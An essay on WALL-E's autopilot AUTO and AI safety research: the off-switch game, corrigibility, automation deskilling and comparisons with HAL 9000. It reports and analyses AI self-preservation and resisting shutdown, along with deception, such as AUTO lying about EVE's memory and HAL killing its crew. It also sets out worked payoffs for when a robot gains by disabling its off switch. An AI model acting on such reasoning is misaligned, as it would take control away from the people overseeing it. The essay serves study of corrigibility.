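AUTO spins its wheel hard, which throws McCrea to the floor and tips the ship. The passengers slide out of their chairs and pile up on the low side of the deck. A monorail car slides after them, and EVE catches it just before it hits them.

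A few hours earlier, AUTO had told McCrea that he would survive on the Axiom. It may have tipped the ship only to shake him off and may not have foreseen the monorail car. But it keeps the ship tilted while it goes to switch off the holo-detector. By this point, AUTO is putting the ban on returning to Earth above the safety of everyone aboard.

WALL-E wedges itself under the holo-detector to stop it sinking back into the floor. AUTO jams a taser into the off button, and the detector comes down and crushes WALL-E. McCrea sees this on a screen, gets to his feet and hauls himself up the railing. AUTO rushes at him with the taser. While they wrestle, McCrea notices a control panel high on AUTO's column and flicks a switch from "autopilot" to "manual". AUTO shuts down in the middle of saying "no". McCrea levels the ship by hand, the crowd passes the plant up to EVE, and the ship's computer sets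 a course for Earth.

### Why AUTO resists, and why there is a switch

AUTO can have a reason to fight for the controls without fearing death. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes co-author Stuart Russell's line, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Even a robot that cares only about coffee therefore has a reason to stay switched on. AUTO's reason is even more direct, because Forthright told it to take control of everything, and it breaks that order as soon as the captain takes the wheel, wherever he steers. Researchers have also reported AI models that interfere with their own shutdown in tests.

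The film doesn't explain why AUTO has a manual switch. The builders probably fitted it for the advertised cruise, on which the captain and autopilot would share the work. Forthright didn't mention the switch five years later when he handed the ships to the autopilots.

It's harder to explain why the switch still works in 2805. AUTO can break controls, as it does when it ruins the holo-detector's button with its taser. Perhaps it can't reach its own panel, or a careful engineer wired the panel so that any damage to it would disconnect AUTO. AUTO may never have seen a captain as a threat, since the panel is high up and a captain in a hover chair would struggle to reach it. McCrea doesn't seem to know the panel exists until he is standing underneath it.

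### The off-switch game

A designer who can't make an off switch tamper-proof would want a machine with no incentive to disable it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a simple game with one robot and one human to study when a machine would lack that incentive.

The robot wants whatever is good for the human but isn't sure what that is. Its plan is worth some amount *U* to the human, who knows whether *U* is positive or negative. The robot moves first. It can carry out the plan without asking, which is worth *U*, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce the plan and wait, and the human then either switches it off (0) or lets it go ahead (*U*).

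Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 90% chance of being worth +10 and a 10% chance of being worth −20. Acting without asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average. If the robot leaves its off switch alone and waits, a reliable human will allow the good plan and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 on average, which is 2 more than acting without asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that waiting is strictly better for the robot than acting or switching itself off, as long as the human always chooses correctly and the robot thinks the outcome could be either good or bad. The human's decision gives the robot free information about the plan, which can't make a sensible decision-maker worse off.

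But the human's decision has to depend on whether the plan is good. Suppose lightning has a 10% chance of switching the robot off, whatever the plan is worth. Staying exposed to the lightning is then worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, so the robot would do better to protect itself and get the full 7.

The benefit of waiting also disappears when the robot is certain of the plan's value. If it is sure the plan is worth 10, acting and waiting for a reliable human are both worth 10. If the human wrongly switches it off one time in ten, waiting is worth only 9, and the robot should go ahead without asking.

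The table extends the example to a human who makes the wrong choice equally often with good plans and bad ones.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a reliable human | Human error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 9 | about 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | about 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Sometimes a robot should ignore the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car's task is clear and the toddler doesn't understand driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

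### AUTO's certainty

In the game, the robot wants what is good for the human. AUTO may want only to carry out its order. In that case, McCrea's reach for the switch doesn't tell AUTO whether it is doing the right thing, because the order came from Forthright, whatever McCrea thinks of it. McCrea also wants AUTO off so that he can break the order, so if AUTO waited for his decision, he would switch it off only when it was about to succeed.

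*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on why a machine might avoid human override, makes a similar distinction. It argues that a machine can have an incentive to avoid override if it treats its goal as settled and human intervention as outside interference. A machine that is unsure of its goal and learns from the intervention can have the opposite incentive. AUTO, which had already called a living plant irrelevant, looks like the machine with a settled goal.

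Suppose instead that AUTO cares about the passengers and is 99% sure that they should stay in space. According to the table, it should give way to McCrea only if he is wrong less than about 2% of the time. He started reading about farms the night before, so he probably isn't that reliable. A kind but overconfident AUTO could fight him just as hard.

AUTO's confidence is the weak point because it rests on a recording from 2110. In the earlier example, where the reason for the ban had a 0.1% chance of lapsing each year, it was only about 50% likely to still hold by 2805. With those odds and the same payoffs of +10 and −20, enforcing the ban would be worth −5 to AUTO, switching itself off would be worth 0, and deferring to a reliable captain would be worth +5. AUTO should defer even to a captain who was wrong almost a third of the time. So a machine that became less sure of an old order each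 year would also become easier to switch off, even if no one cancelled the order.

### Objections to the game

The game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, drops this assumption and finds that a robot helping a perfectly rational human will sometimes avoid being switched off. If the robot has seen a danger the human can't see, it may expect the human to stop it for reasons that are sensible but wrong. Better communication never lowers their shared payoff, but the paper finds that adding a limited channel between them can make the robot defer less.

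Because AUTO kept its order secret, the newer version of the game fits the Axiom better than the original. It also gives AUTO a possible excuse, since someone who knows more can have a good reason to overrule someone who knows less. AUTO's lie about EVE's memory weakens that excuse.

According to *The Veto Variable*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a robot able to get the same information elsewhere might disable its switch, learn what it needs and only then decide. AUTO could have claimed to be doing this if it had sent another probe. The paper also cites work by Milli and colleagues, who find that a robot with a good model of what people want can serve an imperfect human better by sometimes disobeying. Uncertainty alone may therefore not keep machines obedient, because a robot has less reason to listen as it learns more.

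*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) criticizes one later version of the game for representing an irrational human as someone who tries to make things worse for themselves. It proposes a human who reasons sensibly within limits, which describes McCrea much better. He is not trying to harm anyone, but he has very little information.

### Corrigible to whom?

The off-switch game grew partly out of work by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, whose 2015 paper *Corrigibility* gave that name to a system's cooperation with being corrected. In their version, the system's creators are the people entitled to correct it, and it cooperates even though it would ordinarily have reasons to resist. They looked for a way to add this cooperation to a machine's existing goal without changing anything else the machine does.

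Suppose a machine's designer gives it 10 points for finishing its job and some other number for being switched off. If being switched off earns 5 points, the machine will guard against it. If it earns 15, the machine will try to get itself switched off. At exactly 10 it has no preference, but then it has no reason to maintain the switch and won't mend a broken wire. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the 2015 result, this indifference is the best the approach can achieve. *The Veto Variable* still describes a machine that is reliably indifferent to correction as an unsolved design problem.

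Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose dropping the other goal, so that the machine's only aim is to help a designated person understand, direct and correct it. It would accept being shut down, point out its own flaws and ask before doing anything irreversible. It would do useful work because the person asked for it.

Some of Potham and Harms's examples are strict. If a person tells the machine to throw away all the food in the pantry and it gives the unexpired tins to a food bank, they count that as a failure, because the machine is pursuing something other than the person's control. But the machine may close a fridge door left open, since spoilage can't be reversed, as long as it tells the person what it did. These examples illustrate a research plan, and Potham and Harms don't report that anyone has trained such a machine. They suggest trying several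 training methods on models of different sizes, then testing whether the models stay corrigible.

A perfectly corrigible AUTO would have prevented the trouble on the Axiom if McCrea had been its principal. It would have played him Forthright's message when he took command, reported the plant and asked what to do. But the principal in 2110 was arguably Forthright, and AUTO would have obeyed him when he told it to take over the ship and stay away from Earth. It might have asked whether he was sure, and he would probably have said yes. Corrigibility protects the principal's control over the machine, but it doesn't protect the passengers when the principal gives a harmful order.

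After Forthright dies, AUTO has nobody left to be corrigible to. The 2015 definition refers to a system's creators, and AUTO's have been dead for centuries. AUTO could keep following its last instruction, as it does in the film. It could stop and wait for new instructions, which is dangerous on a ship that it steers. It could choose a new principal, but then it would be deciding who controls it, and it might choose someone who agrees with it.

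The remaining option is to settle the succession in advance. The better version of Forthright's order does this by letting the captain take over if the company stops responding. Potham and Harms leave the choice of principal mostly to human institutions, with certification, audits and legal liability, and they want to test machines on cases where it is unclear who is in charge. They also want technical limits to block some harmful actions whatever the principal says. Such limits would protect the passengers, but they conflict with the rule that the machine should have no other purpose.

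Even a clear succession would leave thousands of people depending on one captain. None of them gets a vote on going home, and McCrea decides overnight. He might be a better person for AUTO to obey than a dead company chief, but he is nearly as unaccountable.

The manual switch works for anyone who can reach it, trained or not. That helps McCrea, but the switch would also have worked for a passenger who wanted to fly the ship into a star. A lock that only the captain could open would reduce that risk, but AUTO could have guarded the key, and McCrea might not have known where to find it.

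### A captain with no practice

McCrea is poorly prepared to take over. He tried talking to the Operation Recolonize manual because he mistook the word "manual" for the name Manuel. He has apparently never steered the ship, and he can barely stand.

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial plants and aircraft, explains how people end up in this position. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But an operator who only watches gets little practice, so they lose manual skills and become slow to recall what they know. People are also bad at watching closely when almost nothing happens. The machine usually hands over control after something has gone wrong, when the operator needs more skill than in normal operation.

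Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated system often used to do the work by hand, so they can rely on experience their successors lack. The Axiom's first captain may have known how to fly the ship, but McCrea never learned, and nobody aboard could teach him. The better the automation works, the more an operator needs deliberate training, because ordinary work provides so little practice.

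Evidence from medicine suggests that some loss of skill can happen quickly. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. The centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a bowel examination, but the doctors used it only on some days. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after it was introduced. It measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

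That share fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The effect remained after adjusting for age and sex.

Nobody randomly assigned the doctors to use AI or work without it, so something else may have changed. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme at the start of 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The centres performed 795 examinations in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including those with AI. Busier doctors might miss more growths whether or not they use AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and paid less attention without it, but the study didn't measure attention.

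*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no clear loss. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. They counted patients with at least one growth of 5 mm or more, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

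| Study | Doctors | Detection without AI, before | Detection without AI, later | When the later examinations took place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% | While doctors used AI on other days |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% | After removal of the AI |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 36.3% | After removal of the AI |

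Neither Norwegian change is statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss may fade once doctors work without AI again. Their trial could also have missed a small lasting loss, particularly among the less experienced doctors, some of whom did very few examinations in the last phase.

These doctors had all learned the job before they used the AI, and they kept doing it. McCrea is much worse off because he has no training, yet in the film he rewires a console and levels a starship on what seems to be his first try at the wheel. A real operator with his background would probably have needed practice long before the emergency.

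Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the system by hand briefly during each shift, or giving them a simulator where that is too risky. On the Axiom, each captain could have switched AUTO to manual once a year and steered for an hour in empty space. The captains would have learned where the panel was, and the first one to try it after 2110 might have found out that AUTO had orders to keep control.

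## The Buy n Large machines that nobody turned off

AUTO stops because McCrea finds its switch, but most of Buy n Large's other machines keep running. The film began with the idea of such a machine. At a lunch in 1994, while Pixar was making *Toy Story*, somebody asked, "what if mankind left Earth and somebody forgot to turn the last robot off?" Stanton recounts this in *Director Andrew Stanton on 'Wall-E'* (Movie Mom, 2008), an interview that Disney supplied. He thought a robot doing the same thing forever was the definition of futility and the saddest character he had ever heard of.

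The Script Byline's *WALL-E (2008) Script Review* has a longer version of the question, in which the robot also "didn't know he could stop". In the short version, whoever left without turning the robot off is entirely at fault. The longer one suggests that the robot could have stopped on its own if it had known it was allowed to. AUTO is a harder case than either because it fights the person who tries to turn it off.

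### What is still running

WALL-E's job was to clear the rubbish while people were away. Forthright told the autopilots in 2110 that the clean-up had failed, but the film doesn't show anyone telling the cleaning robots. WALL-E recharges from the sun and takes parts from the rusted compactors around it, so it has kept working. AUTO was still following A113 after the reason for the order had gone, whereas the company gave up on WALL-E's job while the rubbish was still there. The work still had a purpose, because a tidier city would be useful to anyone who came back.

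The holographic billboards on WALL-E's way home also run on sunlight, and they switch on when something passes. They advertise starliners leaving every day. The largest is for a five-year cruise on the Axiom, and when it goes dark, the ship's empty launch pad is visible in the distance behind it. The last ship has left, but WALL-E still sets off the billboards because their sensors don't distinguish a rubbish compactor from a customer. There is also a sign on the Moon for a Buy n Large outlet "coming soon".

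On the Axiom, a nursery robot teaches toddlers that A is for Axiom, their "home sweet home", and B is for Buy n Large, their "very best friend". Children still need the alphabet, but the advertising has had no purpose since the company stopped existing, and arguably since the passengers had nowhere else to shop. The lesson may also do some harm, because Operation Recolonize depends on people thinking of Earth as home, and a child who learns that the ship is home has less reason to want to leave it. McCrea presumably had similar lessons, and he has to ask the computer what Earth is.

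The ship's status report should show the captain what needs his attention. On the morning EVE returns with a plant, it lists seven items as "unchanged". All seven entries may be accurate, since none of the items covers the probes.

A report like this can also miss slow changes if it compares each day only with the day before. No daily report would flag a quantity that grew by a thousandth of one per cent a day, but over 255,642 days it would grow to almost thirteen times its original size. The portraits in McCrea's quarters show such a slow change, with each captain rounder and softer than the last. The report covers the number of passengers and the acidity of the jacuzzi, but it doesn't record whether anyone can walk.

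Finally, the ship requires voice authorisation before it opens EVE's chest. McCrea says "Uh," and the computer accepts it. The check may only identify the speaker, in which case it is working correctly but can't prove that the captain has decided anything, only that he is in the room. It may also have worn out and now accept any noise. The film doesn't reveal which.

### Two plans for one ship

Most of these leftovers cause no problems, but two of the ship's instructions contradict each other. A113 forbids the Axiom to return to Earth, while Operation Recolonize sends it back as soon as somebody finds a living plant.

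Forthright told the autopilots that he was cancelling Recolonize, but in 2805 every machine it uses still works. A rocket brings five probes back from the annual survey. If one of them has a plant, the dock sounds an alarm and a button lights up on the bridge. When the captain presses it, an old recording of Forthright's congratulations plays and the manual slides out of the console. If somebody puts the plant into the holo-detector, the ship checks where it came from and sets a course for Earth without another command.

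Forthright called A113 an override directive, and AUTO treats it as one. But an override affects only the machines that receive it, and as far as the film shows, nobody sent it to the probes or the holo-detector, or disconnected them.

A shop owner might tell the night guard never to raise the shutters again, forgetting that the fire alarm raises them automatically. The guard and the alarm can operate for decades without conflict, as long as there is no fire. On the Axiom, a plant triggers a similar conflict.

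| Situation | Operation Recolonize requires | A113 requires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probes find nothing | Stay in space and survey again next year | Stay in space | Both plans work |
| A probe brings back a plant | The captain puts it into the holo-detector | Stay in space | AUTO has to stop the captain |
| The plant is in the holo-detector | Fly to Earth at once | Stay in space | The ship can't obey both |

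As long as the probes find nothing, a ship that would return to Earth if a probe found a plant behaves exactly like a ship that will never return. A captain in 2400 could not have told which kind he commanded, even by studying everything the Axiom had ever done.

The long quiet period therefore gave the captains good evidence that plants were hard to find, but very little about what AUTO would do once a probe found one. Suppose that each year's survey had the same chance of finding a plant, and that all 695 surveys between the order and EVE's trip found nothing. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut for such cases, then puts the yearly chance below about 3 ÷ 695, or 0.43%, with 95% confidence.

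They could have got some by running a drill. A potted plant from the ship might not have fooled the holo-detector, which checks a plant's origin, but a captain could have asked AUTO to go through the steps that follow a positive probe. AUTO might have refused to answer, made something up, or played the recording, as it does when McCrea orders it to explain itself.

Lawyers have rules of thumb for deciding which of two conflicting orders should win. A later rule usually beats an earlier one, which favours A113. A specific rule usually beats a general one, which favours Recolonize, because it was written for exactly this situation. But Forthright expressly cancelled Recolonize, which settles the question of authority in favour of A113, and AUTO considers only authority. McCrea considers only the reasons behind the orders, which favour Recolonize, because by 2805 the company's test for going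 home has been met and the toxicity that justified staying away has apparently gone.

The ship has no visible way to rank the two plans, so the result depends on who gets to the controls first. EVE puts the plant in the holo-detector only after McCrea has switched AUTO off. The film never shows what would have happened if the plant had gone in while AUTO was running, but AUTO fights as though the ship would have left for Earth.

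EVE's instructions have a related problem. The instructions on its display are to deliver the plant to the "Axiom superior", a position rather than a named person. That wording is sensible because it still works after seven centuries of new captains. But A113 put the autopilot in control of everything, so it is no longer obvious whether the superior is the captain or AUTO. GO-4 takes EVE to AUTO first, but when EVE gets the choice, it takes the plant to Captain McCrea.

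### Robots that leave their directives

In the Movie Mom interview, Stanton says he chose everything in the film to support one premise, "irrational love defeats life's programming". Several robots do give up what they were built to do, though the details are more complicated than the premise suggests.

M-O, a small cleaning robot, travels along lines that light up on the floor. When WALL-E leaves a trail of dirt across M-O's route, M-O jumps off its line and follows the trail across the ship, scrubbing it. M-O breaks a rule about where to drive so that it can clean more thoroughly, though this can look like rebellion. AUTO does much the same when it lies to the captain to protect its order. M-O's real change comes later, during the fight for the ship, when it finds the plant among the passengers. Its display labels the plant a foreign contaminant, but M-O holds it in the air for EVE instead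 of cleaning it up.

EVE goes further. In the rubbish depot, with WALL-E badly damaged, EVE throws the plant on the floor, although its display still shows the instruction to deliver it. WALL-E crawls after the plant and gives it back, because the spare parts that could save WALL-E are in its truck on Earth. EVE then carries out its original directive to get WALL-E repaired.

According to The Script Byline, the writers decided late to make WALL-E the victim in the climax. For two years, the script had EVE being shot and WALL-E giving up its own battery. With WALL-E as the victim, EVE had to choose between the plant and WALL-E, and the review argues that EVE changes more than WALL-E does.

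WALL-E drifted from its directive long before the film starts, and it takes home things it should crush. After EVE repairs it with a new circuit board, WALL-E recognises nobody, crushes its own collection into a cube and goes outside to stack rubbish. For a few minutes it does nothing but compact rubbish, as single-mindedly as AUTO follows its order.

WALL-E found the seedling during an ordinary day's work and might have crushed it along with the trash. It survived because this particular robot liked it. If a hundred working compactors had still been clearing the city, they could have destroyed the evidence that Earth was recovering, even if none of them knew about A113.

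WALL-E's persistence is mostly harmless because it works alone in an empty city, where its order gives it no power over anybody and nobody is asking it to stop. AUTO is more worrying, even though its order, A113, is several years newer than WALL-E's clean-up order. A113 gives AUTO control of a ship full of people, including a captain who wants it to stop.

Stanton's premise is also poor advice for building autopilots. Suppose AUTO had fallen in love with a probe in 2111 and flown everyone home to be near it. If Forthright was right about the air, that would have been a catastrophe, and A113 would have been an order worth obeying. The film's robots happen to abandon their directives when doing so helps people. The passengers only needed AUTO to notice that the reason for its order might no longer apply, and to tell the captain.

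### Three earlier stories

Writers had imagined machines outliving their purpose well before 1994. In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, and a worldwide Machine brings them food, air, music and conversation. Its designers left "full directions" before they died, but each of their successors has learned only a part, and nobody understands the whole Machine. Air-ships still fly, often empty, because keeping the service going is easier than stopping or reducing it.

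A Central Committee is nominally in charge, but it mostly announces changes that were coming anyway. When the music develops a fault, a woman named Vashti complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises a repair and tells her that the Central Committee doesn't take personal complaints. The Mending committee later admits that the Mending Apparatus needs mending. People get used to each fault until the light and air begin to fail, and then the system collapses and kills them. The danger in Forster's story is nearly the opposite of the one AUTO poses, because nobody can keep the Machine going.

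The story does share the film's question of whether people can live on the surface. Vashti's people believe that only ferns and a little grass can live up there, and that the air is deadly. Her son Kuno climbs out without permission. The air makes him bleed, so the warning isn't baseless, but he sees a woman living outside. In the years that follow, the Central Committee abolishes respirators. Most people accept this quietly because they already see no point in visiting the surface, but now nobody can go up and check. The Axiom still has a way to check, because its probes keep flying.

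Ray Bradbury's *August 2026: There Will Come Soft Rains* describes an automatic house in California that continues its daily routine after a nuclear war has killed the family, because nobody is alive to cancel it. AI StopWatch's *There Will Come Soft Rains* (2026), posted on 4 August 2026, the day the story takes place, gives the year of first publication as 1950. The house cooks eight eggs and sixteen slices of bacon for people who aren't there, and reads out reminders about birthdays and bills. In the evening it asks the dead mother which poem she would like, and when there is no answer, it picks one at random. The Axiom likewise goes ahead when McCrea says only "Uh".

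The house can hardly hurt its owners now. The family dog comes in sick and dies, and the cleaning machines dispose of the body. That night a falling branch starts a fire, and the house sprays water until its reserve runs out. For days it had been using that reserve to run baths and wash dishes for nobody, a seemingly harmless routine that used up water it needed to fight the fire.

Philip K. Dick's *Autofac* (1955) comes closest to AUTO, because the people in it are alive and want control back. Automatic factories built to supply the population through a war keep producing after it ends, using up the raw materials that the survivors need to make things for themselves. The survivors get past the standard complaint form by reporting that their milk is "pizzled", a word they made up, and the factory sends a machine to find out what they mean. They can't persuade it to shut the factories down.

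These factories harm the survivors by continuing a job that was once helpful. The same could be said of AUTO keeping its passengers in space. McCrea has a switch within reach, but Dick's survivors have none, so they use a pile of scarce tungsten as bait to make neighbouring factories fight. The fighting wrecks the machinery above ground. The survivors then discover that one factory is still working below the surface, firing out seeds that will grow into new factories.

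## Whether AUTO is a villain: HAL 9000 and the film's staging

Nobody is likely to call Bradbury's automatic house or Dick's faceless factories villains. AUTO is harder to see as a piece of equipment because Pixar gave it a red eye and a chilling voice. It is certainly a villain in the sense that it stands in the heroes' way. But the word can also mean someone who wishes people harm or wants power for its own sake, and the staging suggests that kind of villain much more strongly than AUTO's conduct does.

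### How the film makes AUTO look dangerous

AUTO's face is a single red lens that can't change expression. It hangs from the ceiling like a spider, and the sound team gave it clockwork noises so that it would always seem to be calculating. It also carries a taser, which has no obvious use in steering a ship.

AUTO's voice comes from MacInTalk, Apple's text-to-speech program. In Capone's interview *Andrew Stanton Gives Up the Goods on WALL-E and JOHN CARTER*, Stanton said he wanted AUTO to have no human element and to be "cold, zeros & ones, calculating, and soulless". He thought a voice like Stephen Hawking's would be perfect. A soulless machine presumably has no malice, but audiences also expect villains to be cold and calculating.

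The ship's main computer follows instructions at least as literally as AUTO does. It accepts "Uh" as an authorisation, and it sets a course for Earth as soon as the plant is in the holo-detector. But Sigourney Weaver gives it a calm human voice, and it's hard to imagine anyone finding it sinister. Unlike AUTO, it also never has to oppose anybody.

In the portraits in McCrea's quarters, AUTO is closer behind each new captain. McCrea notices this during the standoff, just after AUTO tells him it must follow its directive, according to the dialogue on IMDb. The portraits make better sense as a record of captains who did less and less than as the slow takeover they suggest in that scene. Forthright had given the autopilots control of everything in 2110, so AUTO had no more authority to gain.

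When McCrea gets to his feet to fight AUTO, the film plays *Also sprach Zarathustra*, the Richard Strauss piece that opens Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The music is partly a joke about a man managing to stand up, but it also makes AUTO the obstacle humanity has to overcome.

### One repeated reason

AUTO's lines are much less sinister than its appearance. When AUTO tells McCrea that he will survive on the Axiom, McCrea answers, "I don't want to survive. I want to live." AUTO doesn't argue with him, as a villain with a philosophy would, and says only that it must follow its directive.

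AUTO never claims that machines should rule people, complains about Forthright or the engineers who built it, or asks for anything for itself. It lets McCrea go on being captain except when it comes to the plant and the return to Earth.

AUTO's silence about wanting power is weak evidence that it has no ambition, because it hardly speaks and an ambitious machine might also keep quiet. Its response to the opposite order would be better evidence, but the film never shows this. If Forthright had told the autopilots to land at once, a machine that wanted power would have had a reason to refuse, since landing would end its command, while a machine that follows its highest-ranking order would have landed. Still, the order AUTO did receive explains its conduct well enough without any ambition, including its lie about EVE's memory.

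The fan-run Disney Villains Wiki lists AUTO as a villain but attributes its conduct to a misread order, which would be a mistake rather than malice.

### HAL's two orders and AUTO's one

AUTO's resemblance to HAL 9000, the computer in *2001*, is deliberate. The film's director, Andrew Stanton, admits to the homage in an interview with The A.V. Club.

HAL runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter in Kubrick's 1968 film, co-written with the novelist Arthur C. Clarke. Two astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake, and three more are in hibernation. HAL reports that part of the antenna is about to fail, but Bowman fetches the part and finds nothing wrong with it. He and Poole shut themselves in a pod, where they think HAL can't hear them, to talk about disconnecting it, but HAL reads their lips. It kills Poole while he is outside the ship, cuts off the sleeping astronauts' life support and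 refuses to let Bowman back in.

Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock and removes HAL's memory modules one at a time, while HAL tells him it is afraid. A recorded briefing then plays, revealing that the mission is about an alien object on the Moon, which sent a signal towards Jupiter, and that HAL has known this all along.

*2001: A Space Odyssey* leaves HAL's motive open. Clarke explains it in his novels, most fully in *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), where HAL's teacher, Dr Chandra, works out what went wrong. HAL's makers had built it to report information accurately and hide nothing. Officials then told it to hide the mission's purpose from Bowman and Poole, who talked to it every day. It couldn't obey both instructions, and the strain made it unreliable. Once the astronauts planned to disconnect it, killing them would protect HAL and leave it with nobody to deceive.

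Like HAL, AUTO has a secret, but it knows which instruction comes first. It faces a small version of HAL's problem when McCrea orders it to reveal a recording meant only for autopilots. AUTO pauses, then plays it.

| | HAL 9000 | AUTO |
|---|---|---|
| The secret | The purpose of the mission | The order not to return to Earth |
| The difficulty | Two instructions that it can't both obey | One instruction that outranks the captain |
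| False diagnosis | An antenna part is about to fail | EVE's memory is faulty |
| Harm to people | Kills four of the five astronauts | Confines the captain and endangers thousands of passengers |
| When the secret comes out | After Bowman disconnects HAL | When McCrea demands an explanation |
| Reaction to shutdown | Pleads and says it is afraid | Fights, then says "no" |

HAL and AUTO need different remedies. If Mission Control had briefed Bowman and Poole before they left, HAL would have had nothing to hide. In the 1984 film *2010*, Chandra tells a repaired HAL the truth, that the ship will probably be destroyed with HAL on board, and HAL cooperates anyway. If McCrea had known about A113 from his first day, he could have prepared for an argument, but AUTO would still have refused to turn round unless somebody cancelled the order or switched it off.

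HAL has more of a villain's personality than AUTO. It is proud of its record and pleads for its life, yet Clarke treats it as the victim of careless instructions. If that excuses a computer that killed four people, AUTO deserves at least as much sympathy, since its order was clearer and it killed nobody.

*Alien* (1979), which Stanton names as an influence on *WALL-E*, has an order more like A113. A company secretly instructs a ship's science officer, who turns out to be an android, to bring back a dangerous creature even if the crew die. The likeness may be accidental, although Stanton clearly had the film in mind. He joked to Weaver, its star, that she now got to play "Mother", the computer in *Alien*. The company in *Alien* was ready to sacrifice its crew from the start, whereas Forthright may well have saved his passengers' lives by telling them to stay away.

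### Is obedience the greater danger?

Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) argues that an obedient machine like HAL may be more dangerous than a rebellious one like Skynet, the military network in the *Terminator* films that attacks humanity to protect itself. The essay compares AI agents to genies, which grant exactly what people ask for rather than what they mean. It argues that debates about machine consciousness distract from the harm that badly specified goals already cause.

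HAL is an awkward example, because its orders conflicted and none of them told it to kill anyone. AUTO would have suited the argument better, because it has a single explicit order. But Captain McCrea would call what AUTO did a mutiny. AUTO obeys Forthright and rebels against McCrea in the same act, so whether it counts as obedient depends on who ought to be in charge.

The essay's best real example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The essay attributes the crash to high-frequency trading programs. Staff at the two American market regulators investigated it and gave a fuller account, which supports the essay's point even better. A large fund had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts at a pace that depended only on trading volume. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and passed them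 rapidly back and forth, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The program followed its instructions, but whoever set it up had left out the price, much as Forthright left out what to do if Earth recovered.

The essay also gives a weaker example, military simulations in which drones might disable communication links that get in the way of a mission. This sounds like a story Tucker Hamilton, a US Air Force colonel, told at a conference in 2023 about a simulated drone that destroyed the tower its operator was using to restrain it. Hamilton later said he had misspoken. It was a thought experiment, and the Air Force had never run the simulation.

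The essay doesn't show that obedience is the greater danger, because it doesn't estimate how often each kind of machine causes harm or how bad the harm is. It also concedes that HAL and Skynet have the same underlying fault, a goal that doesn't match what people want. Obedience has benefits too, as it did on the Axiom while Earth was still toxic.

A Brookings essay recommends stress tests before companies deploy AI agents, along with incident reporting, liability rules and licences for high-risk models. A stress test of AUTO in 2105 would presumably have shown that it would return to Earth, because order A113 came five years later. The essay warns that testing a system before release can't account for what it learns afterwards. Such testing also can't account for new orders the system receives, even if it learns nothing.

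### From robot revolt to obedient autopilot

In early versions of the story, rebellion was the right thing for a robot to do. WALL-E reached the Axiom and started a *Spartacus*-style revolt against the Gels, a race of cruel, boneless, see-through creatures with their own royal family. The Gels discovered only at the end that they were descended from humans. Stanton told Capone that the idea came from NASA consultants, who had explained how the body wastes away in space without proper gravity. He later decided that the story turned silly once it left Earth, and he made the Gels into what he calls "big babies".

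Once the filmmakers had made the humans harmless, the film needed another antagonist. The first design for AUTO looked like a masculine, authoritative version of EVE. In the deleted scene where AUTO itself took the plant, it watched the old clean-up videos in a brain-like room deep inside the ship.

Without that scene, AUTO seems more villainous. An autopilot that reviews the evidence for its order might look worried, or at least conscientious. In the finished film, AUTO seems to be plotting until it plays Forthright's message, and by then viewers have had plenty of time to form an opinion of the red-eyed autopilot.

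Stanton's account of the theme concerns people's habits and has little to do with an evil machine. In the Disney interview on Movie Mom, he gives the premise about love defeating programming and says that writing about two programmed robots made him think people can be more robotic than machines. He means that habits and routines keep people from connecting with each other. He told Groucho (2008), in *Andrew Stanton*, that shopping is one way people distract themselves from living.

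AUTO fits this theme as a routine that nobody has interrupted, but the fit is odd because love doesn't change AUTO's mind. WALL-E, EVE and the passengers all change, whereas McCrea has to stop AUTO with a switch. Stanton's premise describes the robots that viewers are meant to love, while AUTO's role in the story is to stay the same.

### Do villains hide ordinary failures?

Some people who worry about AI think stories like this teach the wrong lesson. In a 2015 Reddit Q&A, Stephen Hawking argued that the real risk from AI was competence, not malice. He compared it to a hydroelectric scheme that floods an anthill even though nobody in charge hates ants. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano similarly calls the powerful, malicious machine that surprises its makers a stereotype. One failure he expects instead is a slow one in which machines get better at pursuing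 what people can measure than what people care about.

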